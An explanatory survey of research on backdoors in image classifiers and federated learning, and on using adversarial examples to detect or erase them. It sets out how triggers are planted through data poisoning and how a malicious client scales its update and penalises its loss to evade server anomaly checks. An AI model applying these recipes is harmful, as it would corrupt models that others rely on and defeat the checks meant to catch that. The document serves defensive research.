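# Using adversarial perturbations to expose backdoors and detect poisoned model updates

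## Backdoors, adversarial examples and federated learning

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern or property the attacker chose. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect. For example, a road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read ordinary signs correctly but mistake any stop sign with a certain sticker for a speed-limit sign. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has changed slightly, by an amount computed from the model itself, so that the model misclassifies them. They exploit a separate weakness that honestly trained models also have. Since 2022 researchers have tried to use adversarial examples to find backdoors, because in some experiments they set off the planted behaviour without the trigger. Most of the resulting defences are for federated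 learning, in which many clients train one model together and some may be malicious.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Attackers usually implant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add the trigger to some examples and give those examples the label they want, so the network learns to link the two during ordinary training. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested this with a single-pixel trigger on MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits whose bottom right corner is always dark. They copied a random share of the training images, brightened one pixel in that corner of each copy, changed the copies' labels (from 1 to 5, for instance) and retrained a standard network on the enlarged set. They repeated this for all 90 pairs of true and false digits. In every case, the network failed to give the attacker's label for at most 0.09% of images with the bright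 pixel.

On clean images the error rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over that of an honestly trained network, and for some pairs it fell. A user who checks the model on held-out data will therefore accept it. The held-out images all have dark corners, so none of them activates the backdoor. The network can also learn both tasks: in a variant of the attack that turned every triggered digit into the next one up, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer dedicated to recognising the trigger. Searching for a backdoor without knowing the trigger is much harder than checking accuracy, and for some constructions it is provably hard.

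The same method worked on photographs. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and their backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face-recognition models trained on around 600,000 images and achieved a success rate above 90% with only about 50 poisoned samples.

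The standard measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. If the test images include members of that class, even a model with no backdoor scores above zero, or about 10% with ten equally common classes. An attacker wants the model to ignore any trigger but his own. Chen and colleagues also measured how often a *wrong* trigger produced the target label, and held that this rate should be 0% for an effective attack.

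Four kinds of trigger recur in the experiments on detection:

- **BadNets** puts a fixed patch, such as a bright pixel or a small square, in the same place on every poisoned image.
- **Blend**, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a whole second picture *k* into the image *x*, giving α·*k* + (1 − α)·*x*, so that at α = 0.2 a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of 200 becomes 120.
- **WaNet**, which Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, introduced, bends the whole image slightly with one fixed, smooth warping field and adds no new content.
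- **Input-Aware**, an earlier attack by Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image.

WaNet and Input-Aware are almost as effective as less subtle attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the WaNet model classified 94.15% of clean images correctly and reached an ASR of 99.55%, while the Input-Aware model reached 94.65% and 99.32%. Both attacks also train the model on correctly labelled images with the wrong trigger. WaNet uses images warped by a randomly disturbed version of its warping field, and Input-Aware uses images carrying another image's trigger. Without this step, the WaNet networks learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp, and an existing detector, Neural Cleanse, easily exposed them. The step also narrows the set of inputs that activate the backdoor,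 which could make it harder to trigger by accident.

The experiments behind these figures used all-to-one backdoors, which make the model assign every triggered image to the same class. A backdoor can also give each class a different wrong label, as in the digit variant above, so that there is no single target class to look for.

### Adversarial examples

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat an adversarial example as the solution of a constrained maximisation. Let θ be the weights of a finished model, *x* an input, *y* its correct label and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

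$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The expression under the maximum limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε, the perturbation budget. For small ε, a person sees no difference between *x* and *x* + δ.

The standard way to search for δ is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + s\cdot\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

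The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. PGD keeps only the gradient's sign, moves every pixel by a small step *s* in that direction, and then applies the projection Π, which returns any pixel that has left the budget to the budget's edge. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and *s* = 2, and brightening it would raise the loss at every step. The pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

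PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points within the budget around each of several images. For each image, the runs ended at perturbations that were far apart, but their final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better.

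The maximisation above is *untargeted*, meaning it pushes the input away from the correct label without specifying which wrong label the model should give. A *targeted* perturbation aims at a chosen label *c*, so the attacker minimises *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *c*) and the PGD step subtracts the gradient term instead of adding it. Untargeted perturbations are attractive for finding backdoors because the defender usually does not know the backdoor's target class, and the resulting label depends on the model rather than on a label the defender chose.

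An adversarial perturbation and a backdoor trigger can look alike, since both are changes to an input that make a model give a wrong answer. An attacker who plants a backdoor picks the trigger first, and training then finds weights that respond to it, whereas an adversarial perturbation is computed to suit weights that already exist. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) write in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that adversarial examples exploit the boundaries a model already has between classes, while a backdoor moves those boundaries.

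One BadNets patch works on any image, whereas PGD computes a new perturbation for each. A trigger also does not have to stay within a perturbation budget. The bright pixel in the MNIST example changes one value from dark to light, far more than a budget of 8 would allow, so a perturbation within that budget cannot reproduce it. If such a perturbation still sets off the backdoor, the trained model must also respond to some other pattern. Some triggers require no change to the image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted backdoors that made a model label green cars, or cars with racing stripes, as birds.

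### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning for data that people would rather keep on their phones, such as photographs and typed messages. Training goes in rounds. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains it further on its own data and returns the result, called its update (some systems return only the change in the weights, which comes to the same thing). The server then averages:

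$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}.$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ denotes the weights that client *k* returns, $n_k$ is its number of training examples, and *n* is the total number of examples across all clients in that round.

For example, a model might have a single weight, currently 0.50, and three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples. The clients return weights of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.55. Averaging these in proportion to each client's number of examples gives a new weight of 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.51.

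Now suppose the first client is malicious and the backdoor works when the weight is 0.90. If the client trains on poisoned data and submits 0.90 without scaling it, the average is 0.54, and most of the malicious change is lost. But the server never sees how a client arrived at its numbers, so the client can multiply its change by ten, the inverse of its share in the average, and submit 0.50 + 10 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 4.50. The new global weight is then 0.1 × 4.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.90. The result is exactly 0.90 because the two honest clients' changes cancel. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this attack model replacement and point out that honest changes roughly cancel once the global model is close to convergence.

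The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 clients, with ten chosen in each round. One malicious client, selected once, immediately raised the global model's accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without affecting its main task. Accuracy on the backdoor task then fell gradually as honest clients continued training. Over repeated rounds, an attacker who controlled 1% of the clients did as well as one who controlled 20% but only poisoned their data.

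A tenfold change in the weights is easy to notice, and a server could cap the size of updates. To get around such defences, Bagdasaryan and colleagues have the attacker add a penalty to the training loss for anything the server's detector would flag as abnormal, so that the model learns a backdoor while staying within bounds. It is less clear how often anyone could carry out model replacement in practice. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates it as less realistic than an attack in which malicious clients embed the behaviour gradually by sending backdoored updates over several rounds.

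### Why the server cannot simply reject odd updates

Honest updates often differ a lot from one another. Data are called IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples are random draws from the same pool. Real clients' data are non-IID. For example, one person photographs dogs and another photographs food. McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case from MNIST by sorting the images by digit, cutting them into 200 blocks of 300, and giving each of 100 clients two blocks, so that most clients held only two digits. Averaging still worked, but a network that reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds on shuffled data needed 229 on this split, with the same batch size and number of local passes. Many experiments use milder splits. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, for example, drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose single parameter makes the mixes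 more uneven as it gets smaller.

An honest client whose data contains only 3s and 8s will tend to return a model that favours those two classes, much as a backdoored model favours its target class. Any test that looks for a favoured class has to distinguish between these cases, and a test that works on IID data may fail when the honest clients' models differ from one another.

A second obstacle is privacy. An update can give away training data. For example, in a model that predicts the next word, a change in the weight for a rare word reveals that the user typed it. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. In its simplest form, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other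 subtracts. Suppose three clients hold 5, 7 and 9 and calculate modulo 100. The first and second agree on 20, the first and third on 31, and the second and third on 12. The server receives 5 + 20 + 31 = 56 from the first client, 7 − 20 + 12 = −1, or 99 modulo 100, from the second, and 9 − 31 − 12 = −34, or 66 modulo 100, from the third. It can't learn anything about a client's update from any one of these numbers alone. Their sum is 221, or 21 modulo 100, which equals 5 + 7 + 9. The full protocol adds further masks and a way to recover if clients drop out halfway.

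Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, which hides every client's update, including a malicious one's. The server cannot tell whether the sum includes a backdoored update or who sent it. A defence that feeds probes (inputs chosen to see how a model responds) to each client's model only works if the server can see each model separately, so a system that uses it must give up secure aggregation's privacy or find a substitute.

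### Counting hits and mistakes

Where the server does see each update, a defence can classify updates as poisoned or benign, and two rates measure how well it does so. The true detection rate is the share of poisoned updates that it flags. The false detection rate is the share of benign updates that it flags by mistake. Suppose 4 of 20 clients are malicious, and a defence flags 3 of them together with 2 honest ones. Its true detection rate is 75% and its false detection rate is 2 in 16, or 12.5%. Even at this fairly low false detection rate, two of the five clients that the server excludes are honest.

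Throwing out honest clients leaves the model with less training data, and when clients' data is non-IID, the model may lose its only examples of some class. *FedSurrogate* (2026) describes a way to limit this loss. The server keeps a flagged client in the average but replaces the layers where it suspects the backdoor with those of the most similar trusted client.

Papers on defences often report the global model's ASR after the defence has run. Users care about this outcome, but it is weak evidence that the defence correctly separated poisoned updates from benign ones. Averaging alone can defeat a feeble attack. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried plain data poisoning with a BadNets-style pixel pattern, the global model's backdoor accuracy stayed at 10%, chance level on CIFAR-10, without any defence. Any filter used against that attack, even one that rejected clients at random, could have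 shown a low ASR. The backdoor may also fade, so a measurement taken many rounds after the last poisoned update can show a low ASR even if the defence failed.

A defence can also have a respectable true detection rate and still fail to stop the attack. If it catches three out of four scaled-up updates, the one it misses may be enough to bring the attack success rate (ASR) close to 100%. An ASR is informative when compared with the ASR for the same attack without a defence, but even then, only the true and false detection rates show whether the server rejected the right clients.

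## The 2022 finding that adversarial examples land on the attacker's class

In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Mu, Niu and colleagues examined which wrong labels an untargeted attack produces on a backdoored model. They report that on models with a WaNet backdoor, more than 40% of the adversarial examples received the backdoor's target class, although none carried the trigger. On a benign model, the wrong labels were spread roughly evenly. The paper appeared at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, in June 2023. Other researchers have since applied the effect to clients' updates in federated learning, and some later experiments conflict with it.

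### What they measured

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and a standard 18-layer image network. Mu and colleagues took backdoored models for each of the ten target classes, computed untargeted adversarial examples from 10,000 randomly chosen images, and counted the labels each model gave them. An even spread would put about 10% of the examples in each class.

A longer journal version by Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, prints the counts. The target-class share, meaning the fraction of adversarial examples that land on the backdoor's target class, ran from 38% to 52% across the ten WaNet models. The other nine classes never got more than 10% each. (The 38% belongs to class 0, for which the text of the same paper gives "more than 40%".)

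They repeated the count with other backdoors, including Blend and SIG. SIG adds faint sinusoidal stripes to images that already belong to the target class, so the attacker doesn't have to change any labels. They also used GTSRB, a set of photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, and ten classes from ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10's. The target class had the largest share each time, but often less than 40%. The table below compares the exact shares from two tables in the supplement by Mu and colleagues with those in the journal version.

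| Backdoored models | Lowest target-class share | Highest | Average of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 (Niu and colleagues) | 38% | 52% | 46% |
| WaNet, ten ImageNet classes (Mu and colleagues) | 29% | 51% | 41% |
| Blend with a picture of a dog, CIFAR-10 (Mu and colleagues) | 25% | 32% | 29% |

The 40% figure is roughly right for WaNet but too high for this version of Blend. In all thirty cases, though, the target class got more than twice the share of any other class.

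WaNet shows the stronger effect, which is a little surprising because its extra training on wrongly warped images should make the backdoor harder to set off by accident. Mu and colleagues seem to have kept that step, since their WaNet model has the same clean accuracy as the original. Evidently it did not stop small perturbations from moving images into the target class.

Mu and colleagues give no value for the perturbation budget ε and write only that they set the perturbation's parameters "adaptively" for each backdoor attack. A defender doesn't know which attack was used, so he can't tune the budget to it. The missing value also makes it hard to tell whether a later experiment that finds a weaker effect contradicts theirs or just used a different budget. Niu and colleagues add that the effect does not depend on how the budget is measured. Their main experiments limited the perturbation's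 overall length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), and they saw the same pattern when they limited the largest change to any one pixel. They also saw it with PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works.

Mu and colleagues report the same alignment for all-to-all backdoors, which move each class to the next one up. Adversarial examples from class 3 should tend to land on class 4, those from class 4 on class 5, and so on. To see this pattern, a defender has to group the results by the images' true class, because each label would receive about a tenth of the total in a mixed batch.

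### How even are the labels on a benign model?

The evidence for benign models is harder to interpret. Niu and colleagues also give a ten-by-ten table of shares for a benign model, and its rows are very uneven. In one row, 45% of the examples land on a single class. In four of the ten rows, the top class has more than 38%, which is the lowest target-class share among the WaNet models.

The figure doesn't make clear what its rows stand for, because the axis reads "target label" and a benign model has no target label. If the rows are ten separately trained models, a rule that flagged any model with at least 38% on one class would catch all ten backdoored models but also flag four of the ten benign ones. A threshold high enough to clear every benign model would catch only six of the backdoored ones.

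The rows are more likely the true classes of the images. Each class's average over the ten rows is then between 6% and 15%, which fits the nearly even histogram that Niu and colleagues describe for the whole sample. If so, a batch of images from mixed classes separates backdoored models from clean ones. A batch from a single class may not, because a clean model can classify most of that class's adversarial examples as one or two neighbouring classes.

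### The proposed explanation

Mu and colleagues suggest that the search for a perturbation exploits changes the backdoor made to the network. Training on triggered images produces some neurons that respond to the trigger and raise the target class's score, which other researchers had already called "backdoor neurons". Because PGD follows the gradient, an untargeted attack tends to reach whichever wrong class responds most to small changes in the pixels. In a benign model that class varies from image to image, but in a backdoored model it is likely to be the target class, because small changes to almost any image can activate the backdoor neurons and sharply raise that class's score.

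They offer this as speculation and support it by comparing features, the numbers that the network's last convolutional layer passes to the final classifying layer. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, they measured the distance between the features of an adversarial example and those of the same image with the trigger. For WaNet, the distance was 48.13 when they computed the adversarial example on a benign model and 15.85 when they computed it on the backdoored one. The distance also fell from 135.91 to 78.18 for SIG, from 124.22 to 75.09 for Blend and from 40.42 to 28.66 for Input-Aware.

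Niu and colleagues instead measured the distance from the backdoored model's adversarial example to the triggered image and to the benign model's adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, the triggered image was closer for all five attacks, at distances of 0.75 to 0.97, compared with 1.60 to 2.64 for the benign model's adversarial example. The gap varied more on GTSRB, where it was large for Blend (0.22 versus 1.10) and small for BadNets (0.87 versus 1.18).

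These distances are weaker evidence for backdoor neurons than they seem. The final layer assigns labels from these features alone, so images with the same label tend to have similar features. The backdoored model assigns the target class to almost all triggered images and to a large share of its adversarial examples. The two groups would therefore be close even if the adversarial examples reached the target class for reasons unrelated to the trigger. A plot by Mu and colleagues supports this, showing adversarial, triggered and ordinary target-class images close together. Disabling the suspected neurons and checking whether fewer adversarial examples land in the target class would be a stronger test.

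### A theorem for linear classifiers

Mu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for a much simpler model, a linear classifier with one weight vector $w_j$ for each of its $K$ classes. It scores an image vector $x$ by the inner product $\langle w_j, x\rangle$ and picks the class with the highest score. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}|W|^2$ on the overall size of the weights, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The attacker, whose target class is $c$, adds a fixed pattern $P$ to $\ell$ of the training images.

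The supplement makes these assumptions:

- Every clean image has length 1 and lies in a subspace that is perpendicular to $P$, so clean images contain no trace of the trigger.
- The ℓ poisoned images come from class *c* itself and keep their correct label, as in SIG.
- A classifier trained without the trigger, with weights $\tilde w_j$, scores the correct class of every training image above every other class by at least a margin τ, and $\tau \ge \sqrt2\,\ell|P|^2/\lambda$.
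- The perturbation $r$ has a length of at most ε (the supplement writes δ), where ε is no more than $\tau/2$ divided by $\min_{j\ne c}|\tilde w_c-\tilde w_j| + \ell|P|^2/(\sqrt2\lambda)$. This keeps the perturbation small compared with the margin.

The perturbation in the theorem is the single $r$ that, added to all images outside class *c*, gives *c* the largest average lead over its strongest rival. Write $r_\perp$ for the part of $r$ that points along $P$. The theorem then claims

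$$\frac{|r_\perp|}{|r|} \ge \frac{(\sqrt2-1)\,\ell|P|^2}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2\ell^2|P|^4+\left(\ell|P|^2+\frac{\sqrt2K}{e^\tau+K}\right)^2}}.$$

(The supplement has 2*K* where the main paper has √2*K*, which doesn't affect the limit below.) The left side is the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the trigger. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

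The bound is strongest when the margin is large. The fraction containing $e^\tau$ then disappears, $\ell|P|^2$ cancels, and what remains is

$$\frac{\sqrt2-1}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2+1}} \approx \frac{0.414}{1.082} \approx 0.383.$$

This is exactly the cosine of 67.5 degrees. The guarantee is weaker with a smaller margin. For ten classes, τ = 5 and $\ell|P|^2$ = 1, the bound is about 0.355, or an angle of 69 degrees.

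Mu and colleagues conclude from this that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger, which is too strong. At 67.5 degrees, the part of the perturbation perpendicular to the trigger is 2.4 times as long as the part along it, and only 15% of the squared length lies in the trigger's direction. Still, a cosine of 0.383 is far above chance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a random direction in that many dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given pattern. The 0.383 is also a lower bound, so the real angle could be much smaller. A fair reading is that the perturbation leans noticeably towards the trigger.

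Even that reading needs a better proof, because the one in the supplement contains an error that invalidates the guarantee. The proof compares the trained classifier with a simpler one, made by adding $\gamma P$ to the clean classifier's weights for class *c*, with $\gamma = \ell|P|^2/\lambda$. It shows that their losses differ by at most $\ell^2|P|^4/(2\lambda)$ and uses this to bound the distance between their weights. Because of the penalty term, the loss exceeds its minimum by at least $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the squared distance, so the distance is at most $\ell|P|^2/\lambda$, which equals γ. The supplement omits the factor of one half and gets γ/√2.

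The theorem depends on this difference. To show that the trained classifier gives the trigger some weight, the proof subtracts the distance from γ. With the supplement's value, 29% of γ is left, which gives the 0.383. With the correct value, nothing is left, and the lower bound on the cosine falls to zero. (The proof also makes errors in the powers of $|P|$ between steps, but they cancel when the margin is large.) The printed proof therefore doesn't establish how closely the perturbation aligns with the trigger, though this doesn't show that the perturbation ignores it.

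Another problem with the large-margin case is that the classifier gets the poisoned images right without using $P$, since they already belong to class *c*. Training is therefore unlikely to give $P$ much weight, so the formula's guarantee is strongest when the trigger is hardest to learn. The theorem doesn't cover BadNets or Blend, where the classifier does need the trigger to fit the false labels because most poisoned images come from other classes.

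The theorem also covers a different case from the experiment. It concerns a single perturbation, shared by all images and aimed at class *c*, whereas the experiment used a separate perturbation for each image and aimed at no specific class. At best, the theorem would explain why a perturbation aimed at the target class uses the trigger. It doesn't explain the surprising result, that untargeted perturbations moved images towards the target class, because it assumes that direction from the start.

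*AEVA* (2021) had already given a related lemma for a linear model trained with squared error, where the trigger replaces a fixed set of pixels. As the number of poisoned examples grows without limit, the share of the adversarial perturbation that falls outside those pixels goes to zero. This is stronger than a 67.5-degree angle in one respect, because in the limit the whole perturbation lies within the trigger's pixels. But the lemma covers only the perturbation's location, not its pattern. It is trivially true for a trigger that changes the whole image, as Blend does, because no pixels lie outside the trigger.

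### Using the effect to remove backdoors

Mu and colleagues wanted to repair backdoored models rather than detect them. Their method, Progressive Backdoor Erasing, computes untargeted adversarial examples on the backdoored model, then trains the model further on these examples with their correct labels. If the examples resemble triggered images, this training pairs something like the trigger with many different labels, which weakens its link to the target class. A second round of training on ordinary images restores accuracy.

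This version needs some clean data, and the experiments used an amount equal to 5% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 99–100% to 0.46–1.39% across the five attacks. Clean accuracy rose slightly for WaNet and fell by at most 1.6 percentage points for the other attacks.

A defender who has only the poisoned training set starts with a random sample of it and repairs the model as well as he can. He then runs every training image through the original and repaired models. Their outputs should match on clean images and differ on poisoned ones, so he keeps the images with the closest match and repeats the process with this cleaner sample. This reduced the attack success rate to between 0.86% and 1.76% for four of the attacks, but only to 11.30% for BadNets. Mu and colleagues attribute the higher BadNets figure to the few poisoned images that remain in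 the sample, since BadNets needs very few to work.

Adversarial examples clearly contribute to the repair, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean images without them left an ASR of 6.53% for BadNets and 12.80% for WaNet. This doesn't show that they work by resembling the trigger, because training on adversarial examples changes a network's weights a great deal in any case. The natural control would be to fine-tune the backdoored model on adversarial examples computed from a benign one. The method's lead over its competitors is modest on CIFAR-10, where Adversarial Neuron Pruning, an earlier defence that removes neurons sensitive to small changes in the weights, left an ASR between 0.62% and 1.81%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, the difference was larger for WaNet, at 5.32% against 16.98%.

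Niu and colleagues extended the repair method in 2024 and called the result Progressive Unified Defense. It averages the weights of the successive repaired models, adds an existing statistical filter (SPECTRE) to find poisoned images, and uses the images it finds to train the model away from the attacker's label. It can also work from a small sample that may contain poisoned images, whereas the earlier method needed the whole training set when it had no clean data. In tests on CIFAR-10 with such a sample, the attack success rate was 1.44% for BadNets and 0.31% for SIG, compared with 3.41% and 3.53% for the earlier method.

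The "unified" in the name refers to adversarial examples. Once the backdoor is gone, continuing to train on adversarial examples is adversarial training, the standard way to make a model resist them. Niu and colleagues report that their repaired CIFAR-10 model classified 76.13% of PGD examples correctly, compared with 77.49% for a model built by adversarial training alone and 0.01% for an ordinary model. They also report only 59.35% for a model repaired after a Blend attack, so the resistance may depend heavily on which backdoor the model had.

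## Two 2026 experiments that tested the finding

In March 2026, two research groups with one author in common tested new sets of backdoored models to see how often they assigned untargeted adversarial examples to the backdoor's target class. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found that this hardly ever happened. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, found that it happened for between zero and almost 70% of the examples, depending on the backdoor and the data set. Both groups also examined the networks' internals, because a perturbation can move an input into the target class without using the backdoor.

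### An untargeted attack that misses the target class

Abad and colleagues took two standard image networks pretrained on ImageNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, and trained them further on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet. They poisoned 5% or 10% of the training images with a BadNets, Blend, WaNet or Input-Aware trigger. The target was always class 0, which is the aeroplane class in CIFAR-10.

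They then ran 20 steps of untargeted PGD with a budget of 8/255. On the ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10, most images changed label, but class 0 was among the least common resulting labels. For WaNet, its share was 1.03%, far below both an even share and the roughly 40% in the 2022 experiments.

Their explanation is that an untargeted attack crosses whichever boundary between classes is nearest, and for most images the backdoor is not near. The gradient that PGD follows fits this account. If $z_j$ is the model's score for class *j* and $p_j$ the probability it gives that class, the gradient for an image with correct label *y* is

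$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,\nabla_x (z_j - z_y).$$

PGD therefore pushes towards each wrong class in proportion to the probability the model already gives it. Suppose that, for a picture of a cat, the model gives "dog" a probability of 9% and "aeroplane" 0.1%. "Dog" gets ninety times the weight of "aeroplane", and its weight grows as the attack proceeds. The attack can only end at "aeroplane" if the backdoor has made that class's score sensitive enough to small changes to outweigh this difference.

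The results at least show that a model can have a backdoor even when its target-class share is low. The BadNets model assigned 97% of triggered images to class 0, so its backdoor worked, but the untargeted attack did not reveal it.

The backdoor may still have affected the share. Abad and colleagues give no count for an honest model, so class 0 might be a rare label on these networks even without the backdoor. They also tested only one target class, whereas the 2022 work covered all ten.

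### Alternative triggers and the backdoor direction

Targeted PGD, which aims directly for class 0, avoided this problem on three of the four CIFAR-10 models. The table compares its success rate on ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255 with that of the original trigger on models with 10% poisoned data.

| Backdoor | CIFAR-10: trigger | CIFAR-10: targeted PGD | Tiny-ImageNet: trigger | Tiny-ImageNet: targeted PGD |
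| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 97% | 98% | 100% | 34% |
| Blend | 84% | 97% | 88% | 92% |
| WaNet | 60% | 99% | 87% | 51% |
| Input-Aware | 88% | 22% | 96% | 11% |

With four times the budget, the figure for Input-Aware on CIFAR-10 rose to 94%.

Abad and colleagues call such perturbations alternative triggers, which they define as any change to an image, other than the original trigger, that moves the image's features into the same "backdoor region". But their formal definition of this region covers every set of features that the final layer labels as the target class, including those of real aeroplane photographs. Read literally, the definition makes every successful targeted adversarial example an alternative trigger, even on a model with no backdoor.

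They recognise that reaching the right label is not enough, and so they try to measure the route. Let φ(*x*) be the features of image *x*, 512 numbers in these networks. They average them over correctly classified clean images, giving $\mu_{\text{clean}}$, and over the same images with the trigger, giving $\mu_{\text{trig}}$. The backdoor direction is the difference, scaled to length 1:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\|_2}.$$

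With only two features, a clean average of (1, 2) and a triggered average of (4, 6) would differ by (3, 4), which has length 5, so *d* would be (0.6, 0.8). The inner product of an image's features with *d* measures how far the image lies along this direction. An image with features (2, 1) lies at 2.0, and a perturbation that changes them to (5, 5) moves it to 7.0.

To check the direction *d*, they ran 100 CIFAR-10 images through a BadNets model and shifted the images' features along *d*, leaving the pixels unchanged. The average probability of class 0 rose from about 7% with no shift to about 90% at 60% of the distance that the real trigger moves the features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

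Their feature-guided attack then searches for perturbed images *x′* that maximise

$$J(x') = -\mathrm{CE}(f(x'), c) + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x'), d\rangle,$$

where *c* is the target class and CE is the usual classification loss for that label. The first term is the aim of ordinary targeted PGD. The second rewards features that lie further along the backdoor direction, and β sets how much this counts. They used β = 1, 200 steps and a budget of 32/255, an eighth of the full pixel range. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models, the search succeeded for between 92% of images (Input-Aware) and 100% (WaNet). Its worst result anywhere was 63%, for Input-Aware on Tiny-ImageNet.

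The guidance did not make the attack more successful. At the same budget of 32/255, plain targeted PGD matched or beat the guided attack for all twelve combinations of data set and backdoor on ResNet-18. The second term did increase alignment with *d*, and raising β increased it further.

The abstract describes the existence of alternative triggers as proven, but the paper's argument is less rigorous. The network reduces 3,072 pixel values to 512 features, so many different pixel changes should produce the same shift along *d*. That is plausible, but it depends on an assumption about how real networks behave, and it doesn't show whether any of these changes fits within a budget of 8/255.

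### No honest model for comparison

Targeted PGD also works on networks trained without a backdoor. To show that it exploits a backdoor, researchers must also run it on a clean model and find that it succeeds less often there. Abad and colleagues had clean versions of both networks for all three data sets, but they report only these models' accuracy and their response to the original triggers, which was at chance level. This confirms that the clean models have no backdoor but doesn't show how easily a perturbation could push them to class 0.

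Without that baseline, the table above gives mixed evidence. On CIFAR-10, the WaNet trigger worked on only 60% of images, yet targeted PGD moved 99% of images to class 0. If the perturbations worked by activating the backdoor, they did so far more reliably than its own trigger. The simpler reading is that most of them did not need the backdoor. The Input-Aware trigger was much stronger, working on 88% of images, but perturbations against that model were by far the least successful.

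The Tiny-ImageNet results fit the paper's thesis better. The network and the target class (class 0) are the same in all four rows, but the success rate of targeted PGD ranges from 11% to 92%. Unless separate training runs differ enormously by chance, the type of backdoor must affect how easily a small perturbation reaches the target class. Blend, at 92%, is the best candidate for a backdoor that PGD actually uses, which would make sense because its trigger is a faint picture spread over every pixel. But the same numbers would also fit if targeted PGD succeeded 90% of the time on a clean model and the other three backdoors made class 0 harder to reach.

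Alignment with *d* is also weak evidence, for the same reason as the feature distances of 2022. Abad and colleagues find that moving along *d* raises the score of class 0 and hardly affects the others, so almost any perturbation that makes the model classify an image as "aeroplane" will move the features some way along *d*. The feature-shifting test has the same weakness, because a direction from the average cat to the average aeroplane on a clean model would probably produce a similar curve. A measurement in an earlier layer, before the network has determined the class, would be stronger evidence.

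Abad and colleagues conclude that backdoors are easier to detect than people had assumed, because a defender needs to find only some perturbation that activates the backdoor region, not the exact trigger. However, their method computes *d* from triggered images, so a defender must already have the trigger to use it. Without the trigger, the defender can only run plain targeted PGD, and can't interpret its success without knowing how a clean model would respond.

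### Backdoors that outlast a repair

Abad and colleagues applied two published repair methods to backdoored ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10. BAN fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, on the theory that noise in backdoor neurons pushes predictions towards the target class. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) trains the backdoored model to imitate the intermediate layers of a clean one. BAN reduced the original triggers' attack success rate to 9–21%, and NAD reduced it to 8–10%. The guided search still succeeded for 74–87% of images after BAN and for 63–85% after NAD.

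They take this as evidence that the repairs disable the trigger but leave the backdoor in place. The missing baseline matters even more here, because a perfectly repaired model would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. They had a suitable comparison in the clean teacher model that they trained because NAD requires one.

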